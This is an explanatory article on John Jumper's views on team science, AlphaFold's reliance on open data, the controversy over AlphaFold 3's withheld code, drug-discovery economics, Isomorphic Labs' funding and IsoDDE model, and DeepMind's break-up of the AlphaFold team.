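Jumper has more to say about how AI research might change the way scientists work. When The Vanderbilt Hustler asked about his legacy, he said he would love AlphaFold to be only the second most important thing he was known for, after getting people to recognise that AI can make major advances on long-standing scientific problems. He also hoped people would think more about what teams can do that individuals can't. A senior scientist at DeepMind had told him how impressive it was to watch one person propose an idea, a second refine it and a third implement it.

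He wondered how academia would adapt to build such teams. Particle physicists at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, already work this way, and he would like computational biologists to learn from them, though he did not suggest how. Universities award doctorates and professorships to individuals, who need to show which ideas were theirs, while a company can pay 15 people to pursue one goal for years. Nobel Prizes are also limited to three people each. AlphaFold's success came from many separate laboratories as well as a large team, since it learned from structures those laboratories had measured over 50 years.

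Jumper's experience of academia made him aware of how much depends on fashion. When he began applying statistics to proteins as a doctoral student, he said, the approach was "kind of disreputable". People saw it as slightly better pattern matching, while "real physicists did proper integrals on proper things". He thinks a field's view of which questions matter affects what gets published and funded, so a researcher has to go along with it or try to change it. He found it more fun to work in a team, often in industry.

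Jumper acknowledged that AI in science has since become very fashionable. That removes the obstacle he faced, but people who prefer older methods may now struggle to get funding, a possibility he didn't discuss.

He advises young scientists working between two fields to learn from specialists in each. The AlphaFold team's reading group usually chose either the latest machine-learning papers, with no biology in them, or core biology papers. He told the Chicago Maroon that doctoral students should sit in on other departments' seminars, where nobody takes attendance, even though they will understand nothing in the first week.

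### Questions the interviewers did not ask

In these interviews, nobody asked Jumper about the alignment problem (how to make powerful AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), whether governments should regulate AI companies, or how likely he thinks AI is to cause a catastrophe. Li came closest, with her question about AI overtaking humanity. Tim Scarfe asked on Machine Learning Street Talk what Jumper thought about general intelligence, but the conversation was about how language models acquire their abilities. Neither Fry nor Flatow asked him about the biosecurity statement.

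This is probably partly because Jumper is known for predicting the shapes of proteins, which gave interviewers less reason to ask him about safety research. When Smith telephoned Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 physics prize and often warns about AI, they did discuss the need for such research.

Jumper may also be reluctant to volunteer opinions outside his field. He told Flatow that drug discovery wasn't his expertise either, and joked to Fry that a Nobel laureate is "allowed to have an opinion on anything" and that the opinion is "supposed to be a bit valid even if it's not". He may have firm views on AI risk that he hasn't made public. He gave no reason for his move to Anthropic, so the move doesn't show what those views might be.

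## Open data, restricted code and Isomorphic Labs

AlphaFold learned from protein structures that other scientists had measured and shared freely. At Jumper's estimate of about $100,000 per structure, the roughly 140,000 in the Protein Data Bank when his team built AlphaFold 2 would have cost about $14 billion to measure. On Science Friday he called the archive "an enormous amount of societal investment".

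In a University of Sussex podcast, he also praised the people who run the archive for "very high-quality gatekeeping and curation", which keeps the data available and reliable. Yates (2025), a structural biologist and panellist on the podcast series, quotes the remark in *The right questions for AI in biological research* and says the archive now holds about 240,000 structures. Curation matters because a network trained on badly measured structures would learn their errors. Yates thinks anyone who wants another AlphaFold should consider what data to collect and how to curate it.

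### What DeepMind gave back

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021 and opened the database of predictions about a week later, under a licence that allows commercial use. Jumper told Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast that in the week between, specialists ran the code and found it worked on hard problems. Other biologists assumed their own proteins were harder. The database let them look up a protein without running any software.

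Jumper told Fry that "the real shock" was that thousands of scientists used the trained program itself. He had expected other people to build useful tools from the team's ideas. At Lindau he said the goal was "amplifying the work of experimentalists", according to Mihai.

Outsiders also used the code to build tools that DeepMind had not built. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist at the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia, lists some in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst* (2024): websites that made the program easier to use, software for running very large numbers of predictions, and versions adapted to particular kinds of protein.

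Emmanuel Nji, a structural biologist who works on malaria drugs and gut bacteria, said on Machine Learning Street Talk that he had spent four or five years failing to solve one protein's structure. He seems to have been stuck on "phasing". An X-ray detector records the brightness of each spot in the pattern but not its phase, which is also needed to reconstruct the protein. A good enough predicted structure can be used to estimate the missing phases. Once he had AlphaFold, he said, he purified the protein again, collected new data and solved the structure in two or three months.

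This is one scientist's recollection of one protein, and he still needed a laboratory and a source of data. Nji co-founded BioStruct-Africa, a non-profit that trains structural biologists. *Advancing Structural Biology in Africa* (Nji, 2024) describes a five-day AlphaFold workshop in Douala, Cameroon, and states that few scientists based in Africa have been trained in the tool. The programme has since grown to 100 trainees in a year, and Nji hopes to train nearly 1,000 over a decade.

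Google DeepMind and the Swedish Research Council pay for the training. Nji also received a Google award in 2024. He declared it in a letter to Nature, excerpted in Briefly's *AlphaFold can help African researchers to do cutting-edge structural biology*. Nji, Cramer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Leveraging AlphaFold for innovation and sustainable health research in Africa* that trained people will keep leaving without laboratories, funding and supportive science policies.

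### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the program's code. Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through the AlphaFold Server website, and only for non-commercial work. The site accepted 10 requests a day at first and later 20. It offered a fixed list of small molecules, so a chemist could not enter a new drug and see where it would bind. Isomorphic Labs, which had developed AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind, was already using it to design drugs.

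Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told GEN that emails were circulating within an hour. Her colleagues complained that they could neither test nor reproduce the paper's claims. Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, had told Nature's editors that publishing without code would be a mistake. They did not show him the revised version before publishing it.

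Wankowicz, Dunbrack and others then wrote an open letter to Nature, objecting that even the reviewers had not received the code, despite repeated requests, and that the journal had failed to enforce its own policies. More than 1,000 people had signed it by the end of May. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose laboratory helped to rebuild AlphaFold 2, pointed out that researchers had studied that system's weights, the numbers set during its training, and learned a great deal about when it fails. They could not do this with AlphaFold 3.

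Nature and DeepMind gave different reasons for the limited access. Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, said the journal considers several factors, including biosecurity, when it decides about code. But ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that DeepMind never explicitly cited biosecurity as its reason for limiting access. The company said a website struck the right balance between helping researchers and protecting commercial interests, according to a Nature report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. DeepMind's explanation is more believable, since the website left out what a rival drug company would want.

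Anshul Kundaje of Stanford accepted that companies need not share their products, but he argued that a paper nobody can verify is "an advertisement and at best a white paper", and that a journal should not publish it as peer-reviewed science. Nature replied in an editorial that most of the world's research is privately funded and that journals should work with companies so that they submit their research for review. The editors have a point, but a reviewer who cannot run the program can check only some of the paper's claims.

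Within days of the letter, which had by then collected more than 500 signatures, DeepMind and Isomorphic promised to release the model for academic use within six months. They did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics could get the weights. According to Goddard's mailing-list post *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (2024), academics had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. Some headlines called this "open source", a term that usually means anyone may use the code for any purpose, including commercial ones.

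Jumper said little in public about any of this. At the launch he called AlphaFold 3 "an evolution of AlphaFold 2, but a really big one". *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (Kahn, 2024) reports that he also said the companies had judged the benefits to science far greater than the added biosecurity risk. That was an argument for launching AlphaFold 3, but it doesn't explain why they withheld the code. When they released the code, he said, "We're very excited to see what people do with this" (IndiaAI, 2024). The commercial argument came from the company, and he neither defends nor criticises it in his published interviews.

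### From a structure to a drug

AlphaFold 3's most useful prediction for drug designers is where a small molecule will sit on a protein. In the companies' own tests, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier software.

A molecule that sits in the right place may still be useless as a drug, because it has to bind tightly enough to have an effect. As Jumper told Ira Flatow, it also has to dissolve, get through the cell membrane, survive the body's enzymes and not be toxic. Improving one of these properties can worsen another, so chemists make and test many versions. Isomorphic is trying to do more of this work on a computer, with models that predict several of these properties and programs that propose new molecules.

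There are around 10^60 possible drug-like molecules, but a company's physical collection holds at most about a billion. *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷* (新智元, 2026), an excitable Chinese account of an essay by Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, describes how Isomorphic's software searches these possibilities. The software generates a batch of molecules, predicts their properties, keeps the best and alters them, and repeats this for a few days. Chemists then make the most promising ones and test them in the laboratory.

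Jumper is enthusiastic about Isomorphic but keeps expectations low. According to TBPN Digest, a machine-made summary, he said in a discussion of biotech share prices that removing the $100,000 step of determining a structure barely changes the economics of a drug that costs about $1 billion. The digest gives this as the reason for the market's muted reaction to AlphaFold. He made the same comparison to Flatow, saying "The numbers just don't even work out," and to Fry.

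Most of the money goes on trials, and most trials fail. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the usual success rates, taken from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA): about 70% of drugs pass the first phase of human trials, 33% of those pass the second, and 25–30% of those pass the third. At these rates, six or seven drugs in 100 pass all three phases, which is consistent with Jumper's remark that 90% fail. If better predictions raised the second-phase rate from 33% to 50%, about 50% more drugs would succeed. TBPN Digest reports that Jumper sees the commercial value in choosing the right experiment on the first or third attempt instead of the hundredth.

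Jumper thinks the hardest part is knowing which protein to change. He told Tim Scarfe an old joke about a technician who restarts a factory by giving one screw a quarter turn and charges $10,000. Turning the screw costs 50 cents, and the rest is for "knowing what to turn". He said scientists don't know of any one protein that would cure autism, so the lack of a protein's structure is not what has kept them from curing it. They still argue over whether the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease is a cause or a symptom.

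But finding the right screw isn't always enough. Jumper told Fry that although the genetic cause of Huntington's disease is very clear, it is still extremely hard to make a molecule that improves patients' lives. When AlphaFold 3 came out, Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist who writes a well-known blog on drug discovery, similarly argued that a better structure "does not take you directly to a drug", or even to a better idea of what the drug should act on.

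### Isomorphic's money, partners and private model

Investors are less cautious. Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion in November 2026. The last two were the biggest biotech financings of the year, according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026). The American investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the November round, and Alphabet invested again.

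The drug companies have committed much less in cash. Eli Lilly paid $45 million upfront in 2024 and Novartis $37.5 million, and both will pay far more if the research succeeds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Johnson & Johnson joined in January 2026. In November, MSD agreed to combine its data with Isomorphic's software to look for cancer drugs, according to Robinson's *MSD & Isomorphic Labs Partner on Oncology AI Drug Discovery* (2026).

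Isomorphic Labs has not announced any trial in which a patient has taken one of its drugs. In its November funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported "positive preclinical results" (results from before any human trial) in cancer and immune disease. It did not publish the data, name its first candidate or give a date. In February, the blogger Dubach (2026) had written that the company was aiming for its first clinical candidates in late 2026.

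When Flatow said in 2025 that AI had yet to produce a marketable drug, Jumper replied that drugs typically take seven years or more and that AlphaFold 2 was only five years old. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved an AI-discovered drug from any company. It is due to decide on zasocitinib in early 2027, but people disagree about whether that drug counts as AI-discovered because its makers also relied on physics simulations.

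Isomorphic's best evidence so far is a 27-page technical report from February 2026 on its software, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). On molecules least like those in the training data, IsoDDE placed the drug correctly about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for AlphaFold 3. The gap was smaller on familiar molecules. The company also reports that IsoDDE predicts how tightly a drug binds better than slow physics simulations, and that it finds "cryptic" pockets, binding sites hidden when the protein is on its own.

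In Scientific American's *'An AlphaFold 4'—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off's exclusive new AI* (2026), AlQuraishi called Isomorphic's new AI "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4". He was describing the size of the improvement, as there is no AlphaFold 4. The results on unfamiliar molecules impressed him most, but he added that "we know nothing of the details". Isomorphic ran the tests itself, and outsiders cannot repeat them.

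Access to each system has become narrower:

| Release | What outsiders can use | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold database, from 2021 | Every prediction | Yes |
| AlphaFold Server, May 2024 | A website with daily limits | No |
| AlphaFold 3 code, November 2024 | The full code | No |
| AlphaFold 3 weights, November 2024 | The weights, for approved academics | No |
| IsoDDE, February 2026 | The technical report | Only Isomorphic and its partners |

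Jaderberg told Scientific American that the improvement came from computing power, data and algorithms, and that the company has no plans to say more. He hopes the report will "galvanize" other teams. Withholding such details is ordinary for a drug company, and Kundaje's objection to the AlphaFold 3 paper does not apply because Isomorphic did not present the report as a peer-reviewed paper.

The secrecy still hurts science because nobody outside the company can tell which factor mattered. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, noted that Isomorphic had spent a long time seeking access to drug companies' private structures. If those structures made the difference, academics cannot catch up by having better ideas. Otherwise, the public archive may hold enough data for everyone.

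Gabriele Corso thinks it does. He co-developed Boltz-2, an open-source model that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released in 2025. He now runs a non-profit company that develops Boltz, so he has an interest in this view being right. Boltz-2 predicts structures and, unlike AlphaFold 3, how tightly a drug will bind. Open models have come close to matching AlphaFold 3, though according to Isomorphic's figures, IsoDDE predicts binding strength better than Boltz-2. Corso bases his view on the improvements his team is getting from available data, and he called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass".

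AlQuraishi and others are also building OpenFold3. *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* (Science News, 2025) presents it as an open alternative to AlphaFold 3. DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code for six months and then restricted its use, which gave competitors good reason to build their own models.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team. The AlphaFold database and server are still running, although headlines such as *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* (Moon, 2026) suggested that AlphaFold itself had closed.

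凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times story, reports that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other teams to work on projects built around its Gemini language models or on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics. Some had joined Isomorphic. Nearly a quarter of the paper's full-time DeepMind authors had left the company altogether, including Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who followed Jumper to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Jumper and Adler had moved to Code Strike, Google's AI coding group.

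Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science research, said its strategy had changed. For nine years it had organised each project around one grand scientific challenge. Now it wants to build systems based on Gemini that help scientists with many problems and eventually automate parts of their research. The Financial Times dated the reassignments to the past year, but a DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many had happened earlier (*Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, 2026).

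Jumper had been thinking along similar lines. In November 2025 he told Flatow that he wanted to know how to combine specialised systems like AlphaFold with language models, and that success would be "really, really transformative". He warned Fry that letting a language model run AlphaFold as a tool would not be enough, because the model would also have to understand the structures AlphaFold returned.

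Moult, the co-founder of CASP, told Randolph that the break-up was "not surprising". DeepMind had picked a problem where it could clearly show whether it had succeeded. "They did it," he said. "What's the next mission?" Other laboratories had also reproduced and extended much of the work, so the field no longer depended on a single company's team.

Moult doesn't think the science is finished. Proteins that change shape remain a problem, and so does predicting how other molecules bind to them. Drug designers need the answers, so Isomorphic has a strong reason to look for them, but it may not publish what it finds.
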